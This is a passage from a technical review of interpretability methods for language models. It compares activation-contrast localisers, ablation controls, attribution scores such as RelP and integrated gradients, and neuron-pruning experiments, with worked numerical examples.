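where m₁ and m₂ are the unit's mean responses in the two conditions, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts. A high t means that the difference between the conditions is large compared with the variation from text to text. Three invented units show how this works with 240 texts in each condition.

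| Unit | Mean on sentences | Mean on non-words | Standard deviation (both) | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| B | 24 | 20 | 8 | 5.5 |
| C | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4 | 2.7 |

Unit C has a larger difference than unit A but a lower t, because its values vary more. Unit B's values are 20 times those of unit A, but its t is the same. A unit therefore can't reach the top of the ranking just by having large values.

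The procedure can overlook units that matter. A unit whose activation is always 2 in one condition and −2 in the other distinguishes them perfectly, but it ranks low because the absolute value is the same in both. The ranking also leaves out units that respond more strongly to the control texts. And it always yields a top 1%, even if no unit is involved in the task.

### The "language network" of a model

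AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the selected units in ten models and tested them on three language benchmarks. Removing 0.125% of hidden units, or about 164 in Llama-3.1-8B, lowered performance with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. With the selected 1% removed, the Llama model continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of", whereas it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog" with a random 1% removed.

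The selected units also responded to new texts much as human language areas do. They responded most strongly to sentences, and more strongly to ordinary language than to equations or computer code. Randomly chosen units showed a different pattern.

These results are good evidence that the units are necessary for producing language, but much weaker evidence that they are specific to it. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that their models show no such separation, because a model without its language units can't understand the question and so fails any task given in words. A model would also fail these tasks if it had lost something that every prediction requires.

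They also tried localisers for two other brain networks. One compares hard and easy arithmetic to find units involved in demanding reasoning. The other compares ten stories about a person's false belief to ten about an out-of-date photograph or map, to find units involved in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. After ablating the top 1% of units, they found signs of specialisation for reasoning in three of ten models and for theory of mind in four.

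A larger test with two of the same authors had more negative results. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* covers 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Removing the top 1% of units did not do significantly more harm than removing random units on any of the six benchmarks. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, removing the least active units did significantly more harm than removing the most active ones. Removing the units chosen by the arithmetic localiser also lowered scores on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

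The small number of stories may be part of the problem. With ten stories in each condition and more than 100,000 units, many units will differ between the conditions by chance, and these may make up most of the top 1%. The language localiser uses 24 times as many texts, and its conditions differ much more. The poor results for theory of mind are therefore stronger evidence against this localiser than against the idea that units for theory of mind exist.

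### Units for 67 grammatical phenomena

Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a much narrower contrast. For each of the 67 phenomena in BLiMP, they compared grammatical sentences with their ungrammatical partners, which usually differ by a word or two. They used 500 sentence pairs to select the top 1% of hidden units in each of seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, or between 675 and 1,310 units per model. They then set those units to zero and measured accuracy on the other 500 pairs.

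The selection was stable. When it was repeated on the second half of the pairs, the two sets of units shared between 63% and 95% of their members, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% expected by chance. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost, averaged over phenomena and models.

| Share of units removed | Replacement | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
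|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% | Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

In the main test, setting the selected 1% of units to zero did about four and a half times as much harm as setting a random 1% to zero. The effect is still modest. Necessity by Li and Subramani's formula is between 0.06 and 0.12, depending on the intact models' accuracy, which must lie between 50% (guessing) and 100%. The figure for the five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B is about 0.44. When 5% of the units are removed, most of the harm comes from how many are removed rather than which ones.

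The averages also hide large differences between models. Accuracy fell by 20.91 points in Gemma-3-4B and 12.72 in Mistral-7B, but by only 0.76 in DeepSeek-7B, which is less than the average for random units. The other four models lost between 3.92 and 5.54 points. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop is 3.9 points instead of 7.61. The evidence that grammar depends on the selected units is therefore convincing for two models and weaker for four, and the DeepSeek result does not support the claim.

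### The narrower gap under mean ablation

Under mean ablation, removing the selected units lowered the score by 7.88 points, and removing random units lowered it by 5.82. Only 26% of the harm from removing the selected units was therefore beyond what removing random units caused, compared with 78% under zero ablation. Taken at face value, the 26% figure suggests that most of the damage under mean ablation is unrelated to grammar.

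The details of the test make that interpretation doubtful. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced every selected unit with a single average over all units in all layers, rather than with the unit's own mean. In five of the seven models, this average was about a ten-thousandth or less, so the test was almost the same as zero ablation. In these models, the drops from the two tests correlated at 0.988 or higher across phenomena.

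The rise in the control figure must therefore come mainly from GPT-2 XL and Gemma. If the other five models' control results barely changed, these two must have lost about 14 points more, on average, than they did when random units were set to zero. The likely cause is spoofing, because many hidden units would never normally take the inserted value.

The narrower gap is thus more a reason to distrust this replacement than to reject the original result. But the original result still has no independent confirmation, because in five models the second test nearly repeats the first, and in the other two the replacement probably did much of the damage itself. The selected units did more harm than random ones under both replacements, by 5.9 points under one and 2.1 under the other. Replacing each unit with its own mean, or with its value on the partner sentence, would give a better estimate.

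### Overlap between types of agreement

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tested whether their method selects the same units for different grammatical phenomena. They focused mainly on agreement between a subject and its verb ("the keys are"), between a determiner and its noun ("these keys") and between a pronoun and the word it refers to ("Mary saw herself"). The table gives the average share of selected units that two phenomena have in common.

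| Type of agreement | With the same type | With other types of agreement | With phenomena other than agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun | 68.91% | 22.05% | 8.23% |
| Subject–verb | 40.29% | 23.17% | 6.78% |
| Pronoun | 23.10% | 15.26% | 5.72% |

Types of agreement overlap two to three and a half times as much with each other as with other grammatical phenomena. Phenomena involving quantifiers, such as "every" and "some", overlap little even with each other. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category for the models, while many other categories from linguistic theory are not.

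The pattern partly extends to other languages. In Gemma, agreement phenomena in English and Russian shared about 10% of their units on average, and those in English and Chinese about 2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar tended to share more units for subject–verb agreement (rank correlation 0.46).

One control makes the conclusion about agreement less certain. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but broke no grammatical rule. The units that distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. The researchers point out that this is lower than the overlap between types of agreement, but it is only slightly below the 15.26% for pronoun agreement and well above the overlap between agreement and other grammatical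 phenomena. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to an unexpected word, whether or not it breaks a rule.

The overlap is also only in which units respond. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not test whether removing only the shared units impairs several types of agreement together, and they say further causal tests are needed.

### When selected hidden units do no more harm than random ones

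In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same localiser on BLiMP and got a different result. To study how a first language affects a second, they trained small 12-layer GPT-2-type models on English and one of 15 other languages, usually introducing English later. They then selected the top 5% of units for each grammatical category and compared the effect of zeroing hidden units with that of zeroing MLP neurons and individual values inside the attention heads.

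Removing the selected hidden units lowered accuracy almost exactly as much as removing random ones. Removing the selected neurons and attention values lowered it by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random ones. So in these models, the localiser found parts of the attention and MLP blocks that grammar depends on, but found none in the residual stream.

This only partly disagrees with Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who also found little difference between removing a selected 5% of hidden units and removing a random 5%. A difference is hard to detect in hidden units because each one combines the contributions of many components, so removing a random 5% already does a lot of harm and leaves little room for the selected units to do more. Removing random neurons does less harm. Differences in model size and training may also contribute to the disagreement.

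The result for hidden units changed when Issam and colleagues put a translation of the grammatical sentence, in the model's first language, before the English one. Removing the selected hidden units now lowered performance by nearly 5%, more than removing the selected neurons and attention values did. The hidden units selected in this condition were mostly in the last few layers. Issam and colleagues suggest that later layers normally repair the damage, but that too few layers remain to do so when the damage is near the end of the model. That could explain why the effect grew, but not why removing selected and random hidden units was equally harmful without the translation, since later layers could presumably repair both kinds of damage.

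### The outlier objection

The residual stream of a language model contains a few coordinates with unusually large values, up to 20 times those of others in the same layer. Models are so sensitive to these values that storing them less precisely can ruin performance. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that the "language network" may consist of such outliers. An activation contrast is likely to select them because they are large, and setting them to zero would damage everything the model does. The paper therefore compares tasks using circuits instead.

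The objection would explain why removing only 0.125% of the units caused serious damage, and why the damaged models produced nonsense instead of ungrammatical but sensible text. Random units are also a weak control for this problem, because they match the selected units in number and type but not in the size of their values. If a model has 100 outliers among its hidden units, a random 1% will contain one of them on average, while the selected 1% could contain most of them.

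Kryvosheieva and colleagues used another control to test whether the localiser was simply picking outliers, the units with the largest or most variable values. They took only grammatical sentences, labelled a random half of them "ungrammatical", and ran the localiser separately on two halves of the data. If it were picking outliers, it should have picked the same units both times. The two sets overlapped by 1.03%, about what chance would give.

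This control answers only part of the objection. It confirms that units aren't selected for their size alone, but the formula for t already guarantees that, because multiplying all of a unit's values by 20 leaves t unchanged. With random labels, no unit has a real difference to detect, so the overlap should be close to 1% whether or not the original lists contain outliers. The control therefore can't rule out that those lists include a unit with very large values that also responds slightly but reliably to grammar. The localiser would select such a unit for its response to grammar, but removing it would do harm because of its size.

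Replacing each unit's activation with that unit's own average would be more informative, because an outlier that stays near 50 on every text would remain near 50. The mean ablation by Kryvosheieva and colleagues can't be used for this, because the single number they inserted was close to zero in most models and so removed any outliers as thoroughly as zero ablation would.

The objection is also less convincing for their results than for the language network. They found different units for different phenomena, and no unit was in the top 1% for all 67. If a few outliers explained all the results, the lists should have overlapped far more. In Gemma, however, one unit was on the list for 52 phenomena, and Gemma also lost more accuracy than any other model. It would be worth checking whether a few such units cause most of the damage there.

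### Why a strong response is not the same as use

A unit can respond to a task without contributing to it. In the BLiMP studies, this can happen because the localiser records activations at the last token of each sentence. Suppose the model reads "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". BLiMP accuracy depends on the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it, so the prediction at "cabinet" matters most here. By the last token, the model has already read the verb. Activations there affect only the prediction of what comes after the sentence, which doesn't count towards the score. A unit may respond at that point because the sentence is grammatical, not because the unit helped the model prefer "are".

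Ablation, however, also affects the earlier tokens. If accuracy falls, the selected units must have been doing something at those tokens, but not necessarily what got them selected.

A unit can also be essential and show no difference between the conditions. The two sentences about the keys are identical up to the verb, so a unit that carries the information from "keys" to "cabinet" that the subject is plural has the same value at "cabinet" in both. If its value stays similar until the end of the sentence, the localiser will rank it low, even though the model can't choose the right verb without it. To find it, the experimenter would have to compare the activations at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet".

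Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how consistently a phenomenon selected the same units and how much accuracy fell when they removed those units. Consistent selection therefore did not indicate how much the model needed the units.

A unit's effect on the output depends on how much its value changes between the conditions and how sensitive the output is to that change. An activation contrast measures only the change, which can be small and still matter a great deal if many later components use it, or large and make no difference if none do. Han and colleagues, who describe the localiser's results for reasoning as mixed, therefore rank neurons by a score that accounts for both the size of the change and the output's sensitivity to it.

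## Choosing units by attribution scores

Counterfactual ablation measures a neuron's effect on the output directly, but it requires a separate run of the model for each neuron. Testing all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on 300 sentences would take about 138 million runs. An attribution score, such as the one Han and colleagues use, estimates the effect of an ablation from a gradient, which is the rate at which the metric changes as the neuron's value changes. A single backward pass, the calculation that developers use to adjust weights during training, gives the gradient for every neuron.

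### A straight-line estimate

Let the metric m be the logit difference between "are" and "is". A neuron has the value v on "The keys to the cabinet" and v′ on "The key to the cabinet". Counterfactual ablation replaces v with v′ and measures m(v) − m(v′). If m is close to a straight line between the two values, then

m(v′) ≈ m(v) + (v′ − v) · ∂m/∂v

and therefore

m(v) − m(v′) ≈ (v − v′) · ∂m/∂v

where the gradient is the one at v. The right-hand side is the neuron's score. Interpretability researchers call this attribution patching, although Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, point out that it is the same as input times gradient, a technique from 2017. Three invented neurons show how it works.

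| Neuron | v | v′ | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 12.0 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If the intact model's logit difference is 4, ablating neuron A would lower it to an estimated 3.2. Neuron B's activation changes most between the two sentences, but B has the lowest score because the output barely responds to it. Neuron C's activation changes least, yet C has the highest score.

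The estimate fails when the metric has levelled off at v. This can happen in the normalisation step of a Llama model, which divides every coordinate of the residual stream by the root mean square of all of them before a layer uses the stream. Suppose a stream has only two coordinates, a neuron sets the first to v, and the second is always 1. After normalisation the first coordinate is

v / √((v² + 1) / 2)

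Suppose this is also the metric. It is 1.34 when v is 3 and only 1.40 when v is 6, because the divisor grows along with v. The gradient at 3 is therefore only about 0.045. If v′ is 0, the score is 3 × 0.045, or about 0.13, but replacing the neuron's value with v′ would lower the metric by 1.34. Attention weights can saturate too, since they cannot exceed 1.

### Integrated gradients and relevance patching

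Integrated gradients corrects for saturation by averaging the gradient at n points on the way from v′ to v:

score = (v − v′) · (1/n) Σ ∂m/∂v, with the gradient at v′ + (i/n)(v − v′) for i = 1 to n

When only one neuron is changed, its score approaches the true effect as the number of points, n, grows. Arora and colleagues use ten points, which takes ten backward passes. Scoring every neuron in so few passes requires changing many neurons at once, so each score only estimates the effect of changing that neuron alone.

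Relevance patching (RelP) needs one backward pass. The model runs as usual, but the gradient calculation treats part of each nonlinear operation as a constant. Jafari and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in a paper of the same name, and Arora and colleagues developed it at about the same time.

| Operation | Change to the gradient calculation |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Hold the divisor fixed |
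| MLP nonlinearity, x · σ(x) | Hold σ(x) fixed |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights fixed |
| Product of two terms in an MLP block | Halve the gradient |

The last rule is necessary because a neuron's value in a Llama model is the product of two numbers, both computed from the residual stream. An ordinary gradient attributes the full product to each number, so it counts the product twice.

In the normalisation example, RelP holds the divisor at its current value of 2.24. The gradient is then 1/2.24, or 0.447, and the score is 3 × 0.447 = 1.34. This is exactly right, but only because v′ is 0, as the second row below shows.

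| v′ | True effect | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 points | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 | 0.13 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.89 |

RelP divides the current output among the components that produced it, so its scores don't always predict what would happen if one of them had a different value. It also holds the attention weights fixed, so a neuron's score leaves out its effect on how much a head attends to "keys".

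In practice, RelP still improves on the straight-line estimate. Jafari and colleagues compared both methods' scores with the effects measured by real counterfactual replacement on 100 indirect object identification prompts in eight models. RelP's scores were closer to the measured effects, particularly for the residual stream and the outputs of MLP blocks.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Since the scores are estimates, researchers still have to ablate the selected neurons to check their effect. Arora and colleagues test sufficiency with a measure called faithfulness. They also measure completeness, which involves ablating the selected set itself. In the formulas, C is the selected set, and m(M) is the intact model's average metric. m(C) is the metric when every candidate outside C is set to its mean value, m(C̄) when every member of C is, and m(∅) when all candidates are.

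Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose that, for a set C, the logit difference is 4.0 in the intact model, 0 with all candidates ablated, 3.8 with all candidates except C ablated, and 0.4 with only C ablated. C then has a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.1. If its completeness were 0.7, the model could do most of the task without C, perhaps because other neurons perform the same computation.

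Completeness is close to a test of necessity, but it lacks a random control. The missing control matters less when the set is a tiny share of the candidates, because removing that few at random would probably have little effect. Neither measure tests specificity.

### About 200 neurons for agreement

Arora and colleagues applied these measures to subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, using four sentence templates.

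| Template | Example | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |
| Verb inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Verb after a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |

Each sentence is paired with one whose subject differs in grammatical number (singular or plural). For each template, the study averaged every neuron's score over 300 pairs, selected the neurons with the highest averages and tested them on 40 new pairs. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. A neuron counts as a separate candidate at each token position, so a six-token sentence has about 2.75 million candidates, of which 200 is less than 0.01%.

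The high-scoring neurons are where one would expect. In the prepositional template, those at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in the middle layers, and several respond to the number of a noun. One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", where the model predicts the verb, the neurons are mostly in the last layers and respond to verb forms or to words that determine the verb's form. The localiser in the BLiMP studies could easily miss the neurons at the subject.

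The 200 neurons carry nearly all the information from MLP blocks that distinguishes a singular from a plural subject within one template. The test does not show that they can handle agreement by themselves, because the attention heads keep working throughout and all the other neurons still supply their average output.

### Why the basis matters

Neuron circuits are about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, probably because the down-projection spreads each neuron's contribution over as many as 4,096 coordinates and adds the contributions of 14,336 neurons together. Preserving one useful neuron's contribution may therefore require keeping hundreds of output coordinates instead of a single neuron, and each of those coordinates also carries contributions from neurons unrelated to agreement.

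The scores fit this explanation. Arora and colleagues found that neuron scores were more spread out than output-coordinate scores, with more extreme values, so a short list of neurons accounts for more of the total. High-scoring neurons also came from many layers, whereas high-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two. Whether a task looks localised or widely distributed can therefore depend on the basis, even in the same model.

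Many researchers trained sparse autoencoders because they assumed that neurons were too entangled for this kind of analysis. These networks re-express a model's activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of these features, but with RelP the two were about the same size. Neurons also had an advantage over output coordinates in two Gemma models, with about 2 and 9 billion parameters.

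### How far the result reaches

The templates make the task easier to localise. In every sentence of a template, the subject is at the same position and the verb comes next, and averaging the scores position by position makes sense only because of this alignment. Mean ablation also preserves everything the sentences have in common. For example, a neuron that the model needs for recognising a relative clause may have much the same value in all 300 pairs and get a score near zero. Setting it to its mean would then do no harm.

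Arora and colleagues relaxed one of these conditions by computing scores from single sentences, with 0 in place of v′. Neurons still gave the smallest circuits, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients. But the sentences came from the same four templates. In GPT-2, the circuits for indirect object identification did badly on new sentence patterns, which is a reason to doubt that the same 200 neurons would be enough for agreement in ordinary text.

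This also helps explain why Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they removed 1% of hidden units. They used a different basis, chose units by activation and measured accuracy instead of the logit difference. Nobody has varied these three choices one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues used less uniform inputs, giving the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a suitable number changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other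 states. On most questions, scaling a single neuron in layer 23 could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

This is good evidence that the neurons affect the answer in the way their descriptions suggest, although the 23 were chosen by hand. Before analysing the circuits, Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. Like the universal heads that Bair and colleagues filtered out, these had high scores without being specific to any task.

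### Learning the scores instead

The scores so far come from a formula. *Matryoshka Attribution* describes a way to learn them by gradient descent, with the model's own weights fixed. Each training step draws a random number k and gives component H a gate

αₕ = σ(sₕ + c)

where sₕ is its score, σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and c is whatever number makes the gates add up to k. Each component then outputs a mixture of its own value, with weight αₕ, and its value on the altered input. The step adjusts the scores to favour the correct answer. With three components whose scores are 2, 0 and −2, the gates are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k is 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k is 2. Because k varies, training produces one ranking for sets of every size, whereas the gates of Nam and colleagues label each head for a single fit.

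The paper's benchmark has two main measures. CPR is the average faithfulness as the share of components kept rises from almost none to all. Compactness is the share of examples on which the selected components still rank the right answer above the wrong one, averaged so that small sets count as much as large ones. The table gives averages for whole heads and MLP blocks over 12 combinations of task and model, and for neurons over the four agreement templates in Llama-3.1-8B. AttnLRP is a method related to RelP that lets gradients pass through the attention weights. Binary masking learns gates that end up almost fully open or shut.

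| Method | CPR, heads and MLP blocks | Compactness, heads and MLP blocks | CPR, neurons | Compactness, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 | 1.77 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1.81 | 0.68 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 | 1.92 | 0.65 |
| Replacing each component in turn | 1.15 | 0.41 | – | – |
| Binary masking | 1.48 | 0.31 | 6.05 | 0.26 |
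| Matryoshka | 2.06 | 0.48 | 6.50 | 0.63 |

Matryoshka attribution has the highest CPR in both settings, but a CPR of 6.50 means that the selected neurons produce, on average, about six and a half times the intact model's logit difference. The method achieves this partly by leaving out neurons that favour the wrong verb. A set chosen this way is useful for controlling a model, but it poorly describes how the intact model works. *Matryoshka Attribution* criticises CPR for having no upper limit and for giving most of its weight to large sets. On compactness, which is more relevant to localisation, integrated gradients does slightly better on neurons. A version of Matryoshka that draws small values of k more often scores 0.69, only 0.01 ahead.

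RelP does much worse than integrated gradients on whole heads and MLP blocks, although it did better on neurons in the agreement experiment. Its fixed attention weights may partly explain the weaker result, since AttnLRP does far better. On another version of the benchmark, where researchers select connections between components, Arora and colleagues found that RelP did about as well as plain attribution patching. RelP's advantage therefore seems to depend on what researchers select.

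Integrated gradients ranks components better than the ablations it is meant to approximate, even though replacing each component in turn took between 63,000 and 144,000 runs per task. A likely reason is that the benchmark removes many components together, while a single replacement measures a component's effect with all the others intact. Integrated gradients takes some of its gradients with the whole input partly altered, which is closer to the benchmark's conditions.

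Matryoshka attribution also gives high scores on arithmetic to head 13 of layer 15 and head 21 of layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B. These are the two mathematics heads that both Bair and colleagues and Nikankin and colleagues found in their searches.

### Attribution against activation and weight size

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary text to compare attribution with ranking methods that need less computation. It ranked the rows of the weight matrices in the attention and MLP blocks, about 1.4 million rows in Llama-3.1-8B. Each row produces one number, so zeroing a row can turn off a neuron, or remove a coordinate of a block's output or a number inside an attention head.

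They computed the rankings from 128 passages of Wikipedia text, then zeroed either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked rows and measured perplexity on new passages. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The intact model has a perplexity of 10.6. If a ranking is good, zeroing the lowest-ranked rows should raise perplexity only a little, and zeroing the highest-ranked rows should raise it a lot.

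| Ranking | Lowest 5% zeroed | Lowest 30% zeroed | Highest 5% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,647 | 762,000 | 101 |
| Average weight size | 91,800 | 1,050,000 | 21,800 |
| Weight size times input size | 77,800 | 360,000 | 38,100 |
| Average activation | 4,175 | 140,000 | 715,000 |
| AttnLRP | 71 | 830 | 611,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.3 | 98 | 653,000 |
| Average of the last two rankings | 12.6 | 66 | 3,260,000 |

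Small differences in this table mean little, since two random 5% samples gave 101 and 5,647. The gap between attribution and the other rankings is far larger and appeared in all five models. With the lowest-ranked 30% of rows zeroed, perplexity stayed below 1,000 for every attribution ranking and exceeded 48,000 for every other ranking. Even so, zeroing the 30% of rows ranked lowest by integrated gradients reduced Llama's average accuracy on eight standard tests from 67% to 38%, compared with 32% for random rows.

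Zeroing the 5% of rows with the highest average activation wrecked the model, but so did zeroing the 5% with the lowest, so a row can have small outputs and still be essential. This is evidence against ranking rows by their level of activation. It does not test the localisers, which compare activation between two kinds of text.

A ranking can also be stable but wrong. Eswar and colleagues repeated the rankings with 8 passages instead of 128, and the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.994 for average activation, 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for AttnLRP. Kryvosheieva and colleagues saw something similar with hidden units.

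As a control, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the same number of rows in each layer as a given ranking did, but chose the rows at random. Random selection raised perplexity from 98 to 1,301 for integrated gradients, so that method's choice of individual rows mattered. For AttnLRP, perplexity fell from 830 to 459. At this level of removal, AttnLRP's advantage over rankings that need less computation seems to come from choosing the right layers, and its choice of rows within them was worse than chance.

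Eswar and colleagues do not claim that the top rows are necessary or that no other set would work. Their scores reflect importance for predicting Wikipedia text in general, so a row that is necessary only for arithmetic could rank among the least important.

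## Pruning neurons: how many can go and which few cannot

Two recent experiments gave seemingly conflicting results on how many neurons a language model can work without. In one, researchers switched off 92% of the active neurons in most of a large model's MLP blocks, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. In the other, researchers removed about 10% of a mathematics model's neurons, and it could no longer solve any problems.

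The difference arises partly because the second group deliberately removed the neurons that responded most to mathematics, and partly because the two experiments used different pruning methods. The first used per-token pruning, which zeroes the neurons with the weakest activations at each token, so the set changes between tokens. The second used fixed-set pruning, which removes the same neurons for every token of every text. Only fixed-set pruning tests whether a model can do a task without particular neurons.

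### Why few neurons per token can mean many per task

An invented MLP block with four neurons shows the difference. The table gives their activations on four tokens from a word problem.

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| has | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| three | 0.2 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| apples | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

The model relies mainly on a different neuron for each of the four tokens. Keeping only the strongest neuron on each token zeroes 12 of the 16 values, but none of those is above 0.2, so the block's output hardly changes. Keeping only one neuron for the whole sentence also zeroes 12 values, but these include three of the four large ones.

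The gap can become very large with more tokens. If each token needed a random 7.8% of the neurons, the share needed at least once in a text of T tokens would be 1 − 0.922ᵀ, which is 56% after 10 tokens and 91% after 30. Real tokens reuse neurons, so the share grows more slowly, but a low share per token does not rule out a high share for the whole text.

Per-token pruning is also a milder test than fixed-set pruning, because it zeroes a neuron's activation only after the model has computed it and only if it is already close to zero. Fixed-set pruning removes a neuron's strongest activations along with its weakest.

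### Goodfire's 92.2%

The 2.9% result comes from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. A shared expert also processes every token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and zeroed the other 92.2%.

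A 2.9% rise in loss is small. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to 2.058, and perplexity would rise by about 6%. Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This is good evidence that most neurons contribute weakly to most predictions.

It also bears on whether neurons are interpretable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the essay that the Goodfire paper accompanies, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. The estimate depends partly on how many weak activations are included, so it matters that the weak ones have little effect. But a model can have easily described neurons and still need many of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,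 Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

### Larger models need more neurons per token

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every neuron is available on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

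| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, larger models had to keep a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept still rose about twentyfold, to 286,000. That is a lot of neurons for a single token, and the number matters more than the share when judging how many components a prediction depends on.

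These figures are far higher than the roughly 200 neurons Arora and colleagues report for subject–verb agreement, because this test is much harder to pass. It removes the other neurons' output entirely instead of replacing it with its average, and it requires the model to predict ordinary text almost as well as before.

Goodfire's 7.8% is also less extreme if the count includes the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. Their rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons, according to inneratom-ai. That fits a shared expert with 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs only 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9%. Both figures leave out the neurons in experts that the router did not choose. The router has therefore already pruned some neurons for each token before the experiment starts, which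 makes a direct comparison with dense models difficult.

The router can also make individual neurons look more selective. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them, and their strongest activations may fall on few distinct tokens as a result. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

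### Removing one set for a whole task

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, used the fixed-set design on four Qwen2.5 models. Two were trained for mathematics and two for writing code, with about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in each case. The researchers recorded the MLP neurons on 800 prompts from the models' own task, and on 800 prompts each from two other tasks, answering questions about a passage and everyday conversation. They took absolute values and averaged them over each prompt. A neuron's selectivity is

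S = (m₁ − m₂) / s

where m₁ is its mean on the model's own task, m₂ its mean on the other two tasks and s its standard deviation over all the prompts. A neuron with means of 0.8 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a selectivity of 1.

Siam and colleagues then pruned the models in three ways, always removing the same share of neurons from every layer. Selective pruning removed the least selective neurons, which respond more to the other tasks. Random pruning removed the same number of neurons at random, using two different seeds. Reverse pruning removed the most selective neurons. For selective pruning, the table gives the pruned model's score before and after fine-tuning. The mathematics scores are from GSM8K and the code scores are from HumanEval.

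| Neurons removed | Maths, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
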